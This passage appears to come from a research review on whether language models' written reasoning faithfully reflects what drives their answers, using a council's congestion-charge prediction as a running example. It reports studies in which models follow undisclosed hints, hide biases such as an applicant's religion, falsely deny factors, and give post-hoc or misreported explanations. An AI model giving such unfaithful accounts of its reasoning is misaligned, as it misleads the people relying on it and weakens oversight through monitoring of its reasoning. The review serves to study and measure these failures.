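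The measured rate depends heavily on the judge. On the same cases, keyword matching combined with a panel of three models gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent, compared with 69.7 per cent from the stricter judge. For the professor hint, the rates were 97.3 and 53.9 per cent. Much of that gap probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor but presents the conclusion as the model's own, because the keyword search looks for words like "professor" while the stricter judge checks whether the answer depended on the hint.

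Disclosure also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, but they acknowledged their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5 per cent of the time. Young describes this as a difference between rule-breaking and social pressure. When a model answers a council's question, the influences are more likely to be social, such as a councillor's stated opinion or something the model said earlier in the conversation, so the lower rates seem more relevant.

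Another replication in 2026 tested thirty models and found that all of them followed hints, although newer Claude models did so less than older ones. This contrasts with Anthropic's earlier report that its newer models used hints so rarely that the test no longer worked. Every model in the replication disclosed hints that pointed to a wrong answer more often than hints that pointed to the right one, by a median of about 34 percentage points. Some of this gap comes from the test itself, because a model might find the right answer without relying on the hint. When the researchers excluded questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint, the median gap fell to 19 points, but it remained for all thirty models.

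They could not reproduce the R1 figures. R1 followed wrong hints much less often than Chen and colleagues had reported. When a recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether R1's reasoning disclosed the hints, the disclosure rate was much higher than the published one. An older judge, Claude 3 Opus, gave a rate close to the published one for the same transcripts. Nobody had labelled the transcripts by hand, so there is no way to tell which judge was right.

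Models may disclose right and wrong hints at different rates because a model that follows a hint to the right answer can usually find a good argument for it without mentioning the hint, which is harder when the answer is wrong. Predictions about whether people would endorse a congestion charge resemble the first case, because there are respectable arguments for support and for opposition. If this explanation is correct, models will probably disclose less about such predictions than about wrong answers in a quiz. This is a guess, since nobody has run the comparison.

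Many recent models show only a summary of their reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention a hint, outside researchers can't tell whether the full reasoning mentioned it, so they can't run the full test on these models. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor.

Where the full trace is available, it discloses much more than the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which models followed a hint. Words connected with the hint appeared in both the trace and the answer in 32.4 per cent of cases, only in the trace in 55.4 per cent, only in the answer in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used such words in 93 per cent of its traces and in none of its 819 answers. The method is crude because it counts words such as "source" and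 "evaluation", which can appear for other reasons, and misses paraphrases. But the difference between traces and answers is far too large for stray words to explain.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

Planted hints are artificial, so researchers have also looked for undisclosed influences in ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,834 pairs of reversed questions. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. In one pair, the questions were whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and no to the second in 126 of 200. It reasoned on the first question that the salt flat is in Argentina and so further south, but on the second that "south of" means little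 for places on different continents.

To avoid counting random slips, Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to similar questions, taken together, had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. And that lean had to favour the wrong answer to the question the model did worse on. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49 per cent of pairs, R1 on 0.37 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget on 0.04 per cent.

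Arcuschin and colleagues are cautious about the cause. The models might lean towards no before producing an argument for it, and probes of their internal activations give this some support. But reversing a question might also lead a model to recall different facts, which would then be the real reason its answer changed. In either case, a reader who sees the explanation for only one version of the question will find it reasonable and won't know that the model contradicted itself.

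The rates for the better models are very low, but these questions are about fixed facts. A model has much more freedom in deciding what residents would come to think of a charge. The council could run a similar check by asking in separate conversations whether most residents would end up supporting the charge and whether most would end up opposing it. Answering yes to both would be a contradiction, though a model could consistently answer no to both if many residents would stay undecided.

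### Unverbalized bias

Reversed questions show that something is wrong without identifying the factor responsible. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, test particular factors using counterfactual pairs, and define exactly when a factor counts as an *unverbalized bias*. For each input x and factor c, they make a version x⁺ that promotes the factor and a version x⁻ that removes or weakens it. The model's decision M is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The pairs in which the decision flips fall into two sets:

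D⁺ = {x : M(x⁺) = 1 and M(x⁻) = 0}

D⁻ = {x : M(x⁺) = 0 and M(x⁻) = 1}

The factor c is an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions:

1. The sizes of D⁺ and D⁻ differ by more than chance would explain, according to McNemar's test.
2. Among the pairs that flipped, the model's reasoning cites c as a justification in no more than a share τ of cases. Arcuschin and colleagues set τ at 30 per cent.

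"Bias" here just means a systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. McNemar's test ignores the pairs in which the decision stayed the same. If a factor has no effect, random variation should flip about as many decisions one way as the other, and the test measures how far the flips depart from an even split:

χ² = (|D⁺| − |D⁻|)² / (|D⁺| + |D⁻|)

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer on 2,500 synthetic applications. Changing only one sentence, about the applicant's religion, made it approve applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one flipped pair, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern when rejecting the application, but said good credit outweighed the same ratio when approving it.

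Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read 30 applications and propose factors that might matter, rather than choosing religion in advance. Their software then rewrote applications to test each factor. Across hiring, loans and university admissions, all seven models tested had at least one unverbalized bias. The gender biases all favoured women, and the racial and ethnic biases all favoured minorities, although the rewritten inputs may have changed more than the intended factor. A few pairs of applications contained odd combinations, such as a Hindu affiliation with a Hispanic name.

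The definition excludes any factor that models cite often, so the 12.4 per cent is not typical of all influences. In the hiring task, models discussed several factors that affected their decisions, including where the candidate lived. A model that dismisses religion as "not a factor" counts as citing it under this definition, even if religion changed the decision. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the most open of the seven, often mentioned applicants' backgrounds in the loan task only to call them irrelevant. A high citation rate can therefore include false denials, which mislead the reader more than leaving the factor out.

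### The test applied to the congestion charge

Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 profiles of towns, each in two versions. One version includes the sentence "Most residents attend church regularly", and the other says that few do. For each version, a model predicts whether most residents would endorse a congestion charge after a weekend of briefing and discussion. The invented results are:

| | Few attend church: predicts support | Few attend church: predicts opposition |
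|---|---|---|
| **Most attend church: predicts support** | 540 | 60 |
| **Most attend church: predicts opposition** | 20 | 380 |

The prediction flips in 80 pairs, 60 one way and 20 the other, so McNemar's statistic is (60 − 20)² / 80 = 20. If churchgoing made no difference, a value that large would occur less than once in 100,000 experiments. The model predicts support for 600 of the churchgoing towns and 560 of the others, an effect of 4 percentage points. If its reasoning mentions churchgoing in 8 of the 80 flipped pairs, the citation rate is 10 per cent, and churchgoing is an unverbalized bias.

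Some of these flips may be noise. If random variation explains all 20 flips in the rarer direction, it probably explains about 20 in the other direction too, which leaves about 40 that the sentence caused. Even if all 8 citations belong to those 40, the rate is only 20 per cent, still below the threshold.

The definition can also miss an influence. If churchgoing raised predicted support in villages and lowered it in cities, 40 predictions might flip each way. The statistic would then be 0 and the test would show no influence, even though the sentence about churchgoing had changed dozens of predictions. The researcher could check for this by giving the model each unchanged profile twice and seeing whether many fewer than 80 predictions flip.

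The bias may not be a mistake, because churchgoers might really be more open to such a charge, which would make the sentence useful evidence. But residents who read that they are expected to value clean air would want to know that their churchgoing had changed the prediction.

These rates can replace the guesses in the earlier calculation of how much the council learns from an explanation that cites only clean air and fairness. Models did not mention Young's hints 30 per cent of the time on average, which would put the council's confidence that the model weighed the residents' concerns at about 75 per cent. In the loan case, the model did not mention the influence 88 per cent of the time, which would put that confidence at about 51 per cent. The loan case seems the closer comparison because the influence was a fact about a person rather than an obvious clue to the answer, but the definition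 selected it for its low citation rate. The true figure for predictions of endorsement could lie anywhere between the two.

### Wording and pressure in moral questions

Predicting whether people would endorse something often means answering a yes-or-no moral question, and models' answers to such questions depend on things that have nothing to do with morality. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave twenty moral dilemmas to ten recent models in over 1.35 million trials. Huang asked the models in some trials whether they approved of a course of action, and in others whether they opposed it. A model with a settled view should answer yes to one question and no to the other.

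Huang measures the failure to reverse on a scale from −1, where the model answers no to both questions every time, to +1, where it always answers yes. By also switching which option came first, Huang could divide this bias into two parts. Let d₁ be the bias when "yes" comes first and d₂ the bias when "no" comes first. Then:

d₁ = ½(d₁ − d₂) + ½(d₁ + d₂)

Without a reasoning trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91, of which −0.21 came from the answer's position and −0.70 from the word itself. It mostly favored the word "no" and, to a lesser degree, whichever answer came last.

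Other models looked consistent in this test but tended to affirm whatever the question proposed. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had a bias of only −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, the model still favored the affirmative answer, with a strength of +0.42. A council that asks such a model whether residents would support the charge may get a different forecast than one that asks whether they would oppose it.

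Written reasoning reduced some of these biases. When Sonnet 4.5 reasoned at length, its bias moved 0.70 closer to zero, but Luna's preference for affirming only fell to +0.22 at the highest effort. Huang's main results concern the answers and don't show whether the reasoning disclosed any of these influences. Probably few traces explained that the model chose "no" because it was the last option.

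The biases were strongest on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided, and mostly disappeared where it clearly favoured one option. If churchgoing works the same way, an average effect of 4 points could hide a much larger one in towns where the prediction is close, which are also where a council has most reason to ask. Huang's partial remedy is to have models state their decisions in free text. Two other models that classified these decisions agreed 99.3 per cent of the time, and the decisions closely matched the original models' ratings of each course of action on numerical scales. So the council would do better to ask for a prediction in ordinary sentences than for a yes or no.

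People can also push a model towards an answer. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured an answer, without giving any argument for it. On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2 per cent of their wrong answers when pushed towards the right one, and abandoned 31.8 per cent of their right answers when pushed towards a wrong one. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8 and 37.1 per cent. The ratio of the first rate to the second, calculated for each model and then averaged, was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad.

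That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing between two options. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's labels, the labels sort them into "right" and "wrong" more or less at random, and pressure should change both kinds equally often. The ratio would then be close to 1 even for a model with consistent moral views of its own. The more useful finding for the council is that a bare appeal to experts or the majority changed more than a third of the moral answers.

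Under misleading pressure, the models abandoned 50.7 per cent of their "right" moral answers when asked for brief reasoning, up from 37.1 per cent when not asked. Kim and Flanigan classified 500 traces in which a model had given in. On factual questions, 34.8 per cent of the traces reached the correct conclusion before the model gave the other answer, so a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch. On moral questions, only 16 per cent did, while in 81.6 per cent the pressure had distorted the argument so that it led to the answer the pressure favoured.

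The nine models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are old, and newer ones may be harder to sway. In the replication on thirty models, a user's incorrect opinion hardly changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to quiz questions. Predicting what residents would think also differs from giving a moral verdict. If a councillor mentions that transport experts back the charge, the residents may hear the same thing at the weekend, so the prediction can reasonably change a little, but the explanation should then mention the experts.

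### Does leaving something out make an explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object to treating every omitted hint as evidence of unfaithfulness. If the explanation is only incomplete, a model that explains the same answer many times should sometimes mention the hint. To test this, they drew 128 responses to each question and kept the n responses that followed the hint. If c of those mention it, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one mention, averaged over all questions, is:

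faithful@k = average of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. For the professor hint, faithful@16 came close to 90 per cent for the small model Gemma 3 4B but was below 50 per cent for two small Llama models. The small models almost never mentioned hints in metadata or hints marked with black squares, however many responses Zaman and Srivastava drew. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor hint is incompleteness.

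The measure can't show this alone, because the chance of at least one mention grows with repetition whenever the mention rate is above zero. If a model mentions the hint in 10 per cent of its explanations, independently each time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 per cent. If it mentions the hint once in a thousand explanations, the chance is under 2 per cent. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the contrast between the rising and flat curves reflects a real difference between kinds of hint, but different mention rates would produce the same contrast. Their judge was also unreliable. By their own annotations, only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. A shortage of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions either, since Chen and colleagues found that reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer.

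Their second argument is stronger. They took the trace c′ that a model wrote after seeing the hint, put it after the original question x without the hint, and measured how much more likely the hinted answer became:

indirect effect = average of P(hinted answer | x, c′) − P(hinted answer | x, c)

Here c is the trace the model wrote without the hint. With the professor hint, the effect was above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, even when the trace didn't mention the professor. So the hint changed the answer at least partly by changing the reasoning.

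This is not very reassuring when the omitted factor is one that people would reject. In the loan case, the applicant's religion may have led the model to describe the debt more harshly, and that description may have led it to refuse the loan. The trace would then have a real effect on the decision, but the applicant could follow every step from the debt to the refusal without learning why the model described the debt so harshly. The trace is also misleading, not just incomplete, because it presents the debt as decisive even though the model approved the loan with the same debt when the sentence about religion was different.

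Other omissions are harmless. Someone who asks for the sum of 36 and 59 loses nothing if the model's explanation leaves out its lookup table. A useful test is whether knowing the missing factor would change what readers do with the prediction. In the congestion-charge example, clean air might have influenced the prediction, as the model said. But residents who thought their religion should be irrelevant would still discard the prediction if they learned that religion had influenced it too, so for them the explanation needs to include at least all factors of that kind.

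Zaman and Srivastava recommend that people test directly for any factors they already know they're worried about, rather than rely on traces alone. When people don't know which factors to test, asking the model for repeated explanations could help. If the model mentions churchgoing in a tenth of its explanations, a council that collects sixteen of them will probably see it at least once, and can then build counterfactual pairs to test whether it changes the answer. This won't find influences that the model never mentions.

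## Is the answer settled before the reasoning is written?

An influence can be missing from every explanation if it affects the answer before the explanation starts. The network processes the whole question before it produces the first word of its reasoning, and by then it may already have arrived at "most residents would support the charge". The reasoning that follows would then be post-hoc rationalization rather than working memory used to reach the answer.

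A "settled" answer may be one the model leans towards early on, one it gives whether or not it reasons first, or one it keeps whatever the reasoning turns out to be. There is good evidence for early leanings and, on easy questions, for answers that don't need the reasoning, but much less for answers that no reasoning could change.

### Cutting off and corrupting the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced several tests that others have since borrowed. They had a chat model with 175 billion parameters answer eight sets of multiple-choice questions, usually with three to six sentences of reasoning, and then interfered with the reasoning in four ways:

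1. They cut it off after each sentence and asked for the answer at once.
2. They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
3. They replaced all of it with rows of dots.
4. They reworded the beginning and let the model write the rest.

The dots did not make the model more accurate, and the rewording made little difference. So the benefit of reasoning on these questions came neither from extra computation alone nor from specific wording.

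Cutting the trace short or inserting mistakes into it shows how far the answer depends on it. Lanham and colleagues plot the share of answers after each sentence that match the answer after the whole trace. They then measure the area above the curve, which is roughly the average share of answers that don't match. If 60 per cent of answers match with no reasoning, and 70, 80, 90 and 100 per cent match after one, two, three and four sentences, the area is 0.2. An area of 0 means that cutting the trace never changed an answer.

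The scores ranged from 0.44 for algebra problems to 0.02 for easy school science. Reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on the three lowest-scoring sets of questions. A test that inserted mistakes into the reasoning ranked the tasks in almost the same order. A prediction about a congestion charge is probably more like the science questions than the algebra problems, because the model can answer without working anything out.

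A trace can affect the answer without improving it. On a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point, but the score was 0.26, the second highest. On another task, reasoning made the model less accurate. So if the council found that reasoning did not improve the model's predictions, it could not conclude that the reasoning had no effect on them.

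Lanham and colleagues, like nostalgebraist, accept that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. These tests can show that the written reasoning did not produce the answer, but not that the reasoning is false.

### Reading the answer in advance

A researcher with access to a model's internal activity can look there for the answer before the model starts its reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this with five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether a statement about sport is plausible, or whether a social act is acceptable.

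The questions about social acts, such as "keeping things clean" and "telling on people", come closest to endorsement because they ask for approval rather than a fact. They still differ from the council's question, which asks what particular people would think after a weekend of discussion. The social-act questions describe an act in a few words, with no circumstances, and ask what is appropriate in general.

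Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". At the final colon, before the model had written anything, Cox and colleagues recorded the activations in each layer, which form a long list of numbers, or vector. They then built a probe, a simple formula for reading the answer off that vector:

1. They sorted 500 training questions by the answer that the model eventually gave, and averaged the vectors x in each group: μ_yes is the average for the questions it answered yes, and μ_no the average for those it answered no.
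2. They subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, w = μ_yes − μ_no.
3. For each of 500 new questions, they measured how closely the vector pointed in that direction: s = cos(x, w).

A high score s predicts yes. Cox and colleagues shuffled which option came first and grouped the answers by meaning, so the probe couldn't work by predicting the letter A or B. They report the probe's AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

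| Model | Social acts: AUC | Social acts: accuracy without and with reasoning | Logic: AUC | Logic: accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.996 | 78.6%, 81.2% | 0.688 | 62.4%, 62.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 89.8%, 88.6% | 0.878 | 65.4%, 89.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.993 | 85.8%, 85.4% | 0.707 | 64.2%, 67.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.998 | 88.0%, 86.6% | 0.690 | 72.4%, 83.2% |
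| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.998 | 87.0%, 86.4% | 0.778 | 78.4%, 88.6% |

The probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly on social acts, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy for four of the five models. It did worse on logic, where reasoning usually helped. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out the logic answers while writing their reasoning, but have usually settled the social ones beforehand.

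The contrast between the tasks is convincing, but the same pattern doesn't hold across models within the logic task. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on that task, about 24 points, and also had the most successful probe. So reasoning can still help even when a probe can read the answer early with moderate success.

The probe may also be detecting how bad an act sounds rather than a decision about it. "Telling on people" sounds bad, and if a model nearly always says no to acts that sound bad, any internal representation of how the act sounds will predict the answer, whether or not the model has in any sense decided. Cox and colleagues accept a similar point, as they think the probes pick up general concepts such as "implausible", which determine the answer once they are active for a particular question.

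That might be enough for the council. If a researcher could read the prediction from the network before the model mentioned clean air, whatever determines the prediction would already be present. But the probe wouldn't show what that was. The prediction might come from weighing the residents' comments in a single pass, or only from the fact that most of the residents are retired.

### Pushing the answer the other way

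A signal can predict an answer without causing it. To test for causation, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations at every token the model wrote:

x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards yes and a negative one towards no. The experiment used questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer with increasing strength.

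Any hard enough push might make a model incoherent, and a model that guesses at yes-or-no questions will change about half its answers. As a control, the researchers therefore pushed the models equally hard in a random direction at right angles to w in other runs. These pushes also changed answers, levelling off at around half. Pushes along w changed more answers for every model and task, and the gap was widest for the two largest models, whose answers changed less under random pushes.

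Two patterns stood out in what the models wrote under pressure. In one, the model invented a premise. Qwen 2.5 1.5B had originally judged "telling on people" inappropriate. After a push towards yes, it wrote that this was another name for whistleblowing, called it commendable, and approved. In the other, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. Gemma 2 2B correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then called it implausible that limes were the cheapest.

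If the council read carefully, it could catch a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. An invented premise is harder to catch, especially if it concerns people's attitudes. Anyone can check another pushed model's claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball, but "residents here care deeply about clean air" would sound reasonable in almost any town.

Much of the pushed reasoning fitted neither pattern, because it had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Cox and colleagues checked the consistency of their judge, another language model, by having it classify 200 traces twice. On the first pass it put 108 in this incoherent group, 47 under invented premises and 40 under conclusions that don't follow. The two passes agreed on 81.5 per cent of traces. Harder pushes produced more incoherence, so part of the effect is damage to the model's reasoning. The experiment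 also doesn't show how often models invent premises without being pushed.

### How firmly models hold an early answer

Cox and colleagues' tests with altered traces suggest that the reasoning can still affect the answer even when the answer is readable in advance. For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. They replaced the reasoning with dots, or with a version that GPT-5 had minimally edited to imply the opposite answer without stating it.

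On social acts, the dots changed 0 to 2 per cent of answers (none or one in 50), and the misleading reasoning changed 10 to 38 per cent. On anachronisms, the dots changed 2 to 14 per cent and the misleading reasoning 52 to 78 per cent. So these models usually reached the same answer without their reasoning, but often changed it when the reasoning pointed the other way. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn them. Of the four kinds of answer, those about social acts were overturned least often.

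The steering test leaves a similar gap. Because the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, some of its effect may have come from directly making the word "yes" more likely, rather than from acting through the model's earlier leaning. Cox and colleagues suggest stopping the steering just before the final answer, but have not tried it.

The five models are also small, and none had been trained to reason at length before answering. In an appendix, Cox and colleagues repeat the experiment on a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Its probes were much weaker on every task except anachronisms, and even on anachronisms, pushing along the probe's direction worked barely better than pushing at random. They suggest that reasoning models decide more while they write, but the method may just work poorly on these models. Another method may work better, since *Reasoning Models Confabulate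 to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) alters the internal record of what the user asked for in six reasoning models. With results from one reasoning model, it is hard to say whether the models a council would use today settle such questions early.

How firmly a model holds its answer probably varies between questions as well as between models. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this using the probabilities P₁ to Pₙ that a model gives to the n possible answers without reasoning:

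uncertainty = −(P₁ log P₁ + … + Pₙ log Pₙ) / log n

Uncertainty is 0 when the model is completely confident in one answer and 1 when it splits its probability evenly between the two. A model that puts 95 per cent on support for the charge and 5 per cent on opposition has an uncertainty of about 0.29. At 55 and 45 per cent, the uncertainty is about 0.99.

Wan and colleagues found that models that were more confident at the start wrote shorter reasoning, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the alternatives, and more often kept their initial answers. When models were less confident, their answers changed more readily and depended more on the quality of the reasoning. The initial belief affected both what the model wrote and how it used that reasoning. These are correlations, mostly from one 7-billion-parameter model on common-sense questions, but they make it plausible that the written reasoning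 partly determines the answer.

This is awkward for the council because reasoning would matter most in towns where the prediction is close, and Huang found that wording affects moral answers most in close cases. The trace would therefore influence the answer in the same cases where irrelevant features of the question can most affect the trace.

### Reasons written before and after a verdict

If the council asks for a yes or no and then for an explanation, the explanation cannot have produced the answer, because the model wrote it afterward. Comparing such explanations with reasoning written before an answer gives some idea of whether the earlier reasoning makes a difference.

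Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, compared the reasoning models write before making a choice with the explanations they write after making one. They used 640 short dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model has to choose which of two groups to save. The groups vary in size, age, gender, fitness and social status.

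A second model sorted the reasons into sixteen kinds. Eight appealed to outcomes (consequentialist), such as the number of lives saved or what someone might contribute in future. The other eight appealed to rules and duties (deontological), such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. Samway and colleagues subtracted the deontological share from the consequentialist share, so a score of +1 means all the reasons were consequentialist and −1 means all were deontological.

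Consequentialist reasons made up about 53 per cent of the total when reasons were written before the choice (an average score of +0.052) and about 62 per cent when they were written after it (+0.230). Reasons written first were therefore almost evenly split on average, although the paper's abstract says that they tend to favour deontological principles. They were mostly deontological only in dilemmas about gender (−0.143) or social status (−0.042).

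The choices changed as well. On a scale where 0 means always saving the smaller group and 1 means always saving the larger, models scored 0.792 when they reasoned first and 0.641 when they chose first. So models that reasoned first saved the larger group more often, yet appealed less to consequences. Samway and colleagues suggest that models that choose first rely on associations with the people described, such as how much a doctor is worth compared with a criminal, and then defend the choice by its consequences. This would explain why the choices and the stated reasons shifted in opposite directions, but nobody has tested it directly.

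If ordinary reasoning only justified an answer that the model would have given anyway, the two conditions should have produced similar choices. Samway and colleagues also found that reasons written before the answer tracked more closely how often models saved the larger group, though this compares models with one another and doesn't show how a model made any single choice. The council would do better to ask for reasons first. However, it shouldn't treat an appeal to consequences as a sign of rationalization, because reasoning models, which reason before answering, also gave more consequentialist reasons than similar ordinary models.

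The two conditions also used different instructions, and that difference alone can change a verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In a sample of 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt, without changing the order of verdict and explanation, changed 22.5 per cent. Some of the apparent effect of reasoning first may therefore come from changing the prompt in any way.

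Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also looked for early commitment in the text of 9,819 traces from three reasoning models. A trace counted as committed early if it took a side in the first third of its analysis, before considering both parties in a balanced way. Opening summaries of the story did not count as analysis. By this standard, 58.3 per cent of traces committed early. The rate was 51.2 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 55.1 per cent for DeepSeek's R1 and 68.4 per cent for Alibaba's QwQ-32B. A language model classified the traces, and its labels matched those of human readers on 87 per cent of 99 traces.

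This suggests that larger reasoning models often commit early on moral questions too, but it is evidence only about the text, not the network. A model might state a view early to test it. That seems to be less common, because only 28.4 per cent of traces contained a serious attempt to re-examine the reasoning, though the figure for Claude was 50 per cent. The coding of re-examination needs some caution, because the main text reports some form of it in 45.8 per cent of traces and an appendix reports 85.6 per cent, with no explanation of the difference.

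### Inserting a thought

If a model's answer were fixed early, nothing in the reasoning trace could change it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, using a method they call Thought Injection. They placed a sentence of their own at the start of the trace, so that the model continued as if it had written the sentence itself. They gave R1 and two Qwen3 models 50 requests for lists, each with one item that the model almost always included, such as Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century.

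Some of the inserted sentences gave a mild reason for leaving the item out, such as pseudoscientific groups' misuse of Einstein's name. Others gave an outrageous one, that Einstein was human and the writer hated humans. The expected item appeared in over 99 per cent of answers without an inserted sentence, but in 7 to 44 per cent of answers after one, depending on the model and the kind of reason. R1 kept the item most often, in 44 per cent of its answers after a mild reason and 26 per cent after an outrageous one.

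So one sentence in a model's trace can change an answer that the model otherwise gives more than 99 times in 100. But "I should avoid Einstein" states a decision, and the reason attached to it hardly matters. The experiment therefore shows that these models carry out decisions stated in their traces, but not that considerations in a trace determine what they conclude. GPT-5's edited traces are a better test of that because they implied an answer without stating it. They changed far fewer answers about social acts, though in different models.

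The council could insert "I should predict that residents will oppose the charge", which would probably change the prediction, but the council would learn little from it. Inserting "The buses in this town run once an hour" would be more informative, because predicted support should fall if residents' alternatives to driving play a part in the model's reasoning.

Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left the item out. The models acknowledged an outrageous reason in 1 to 18 per cent of cases and a mild one in 14 to 71 per cent. Otherwise they usually gave a respectable reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. These rates may be somewhat too low, because the researchers apparently asked the follow-up question for every sample, including those in which the item had stayed on the list. Even so, an explanation that the council asks for afterwards can misreport a trace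 that did determine the answer.

### Nudged reasoning

According to another account, called nudged reasoning, a hidden influence gradually shifts the reasoning rather than fixing the answer in advance. As a model writes, it makes many small choices, such as which fact to bring up, how to describe it, and whether to reconsider. The influence makes sentences favoring one side slightly more likely at each choice, and the model then follows the resulting reasoning to its answer.

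Small nudges to individual sentences can add up to a larger shift in the prediction. Suppose a trace contains 11 sentences that each count for or against the congestion charge, and the model predicts whichever side the majority favour. If each sentence is equally likely to go either way, the model predicts support half the time. If residents' churchgoing raises the chance of a favourable sentence from 50 to 60 per cent, the model predicts support about 75 per cent of the time, or about 83 per cent with 21 sentences. These figures assume that the sentences are independent. In a real trace, later sentences build on earlier ones, so an early nudge could matter more.

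Nudges are hard to spot by reading such a trace, because each sentence is something the model might well have written anyway. This also suggests an innocent explanation for the omissions in planted-hint experiments. Writing "most residents attend church" may not help the model reach its answer, so the sentence doesn't appear, even if nothing in training discouraged it.

The account fits Zaman and Srivastava's finding that a hint changed answers partly by changing the reasoning. But it would also fit almost any result in which the trace matters somewhat but not completely. To support this account in particular, researchers would need to show that the effect builds gradually as the trace grows.

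### What each account predicts for the charge

Suppose a model usually predicts that a town will support the congestion charge if the description says most residents attend church, and oppose it if the description says few do. Its reasoning mentions only clean air and fairness. The accounts imply different results if a researcher intervenes.

| Intervention | The answer is settled beforehand | The trace works the answer out | The influence nudges each step |
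|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the prediction with no reasoning | Almost always support | Often a different prediction | Support, but less reliably |
| Read the network before the first written word | The probe predicts the answer almost perfectly | The probe does little better than chance | The probe does better than chance, and improves as the trace grows |
| Keep the first half of the trace, but change the question to say that few residents attend church | Opposition, whatever the kept sentences say | Support, if the kept sentences contain the working | Somewhere in between, closer to support the more sentences the researcher keeps |

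The accounts also differ on what role the words "clean air" played. If the answer was settled beforehand, those words did not produce the prediction, though they might still describe it correctly. If the trace worked the answer out, clean air helped produce the prediction, and telling the model that the town's air is already clean should change the prediction. If churchgoing nudged each step, clean air did affect the prediction, but churchgoing influenced how often and how favourably the model mentioned it.

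When the model leans heavily one way about a town, the best guess seems to be that it settled its answer before writing the reasoning, because the models Cox and colleagues tested hardly needed their reasoning to judge social acts. For a close call, nudged reasoning seems more likely. Both guesses extrapolate from quizzes and brief moral judgements to forecasts of what other people would come to think, and from mostly small models to much larger ones.

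The council can't see inside a commercial model, but it can ask for the prediction 20 times with reasoning and 20 times without. If the model predicts support 19 times with reasoning and 11 times without, asking for reasoning changed the prediction, and the council should look more closely at the written reasons. If the model predicts support 19 times either way, the written reasons probably contributed little, and the council should look for the cause in what it told the model about the town.

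## Do the reasons attributed to people drive the prediction?

A model that predicts residents will support the congestion charge may also generate a story in which they arrive worried about the cost, hear the figures on childhood asthma, and change their minds over the weekend. If this story persuades the council to believe the prediction, it matters whether the prediction depended on any of those events.

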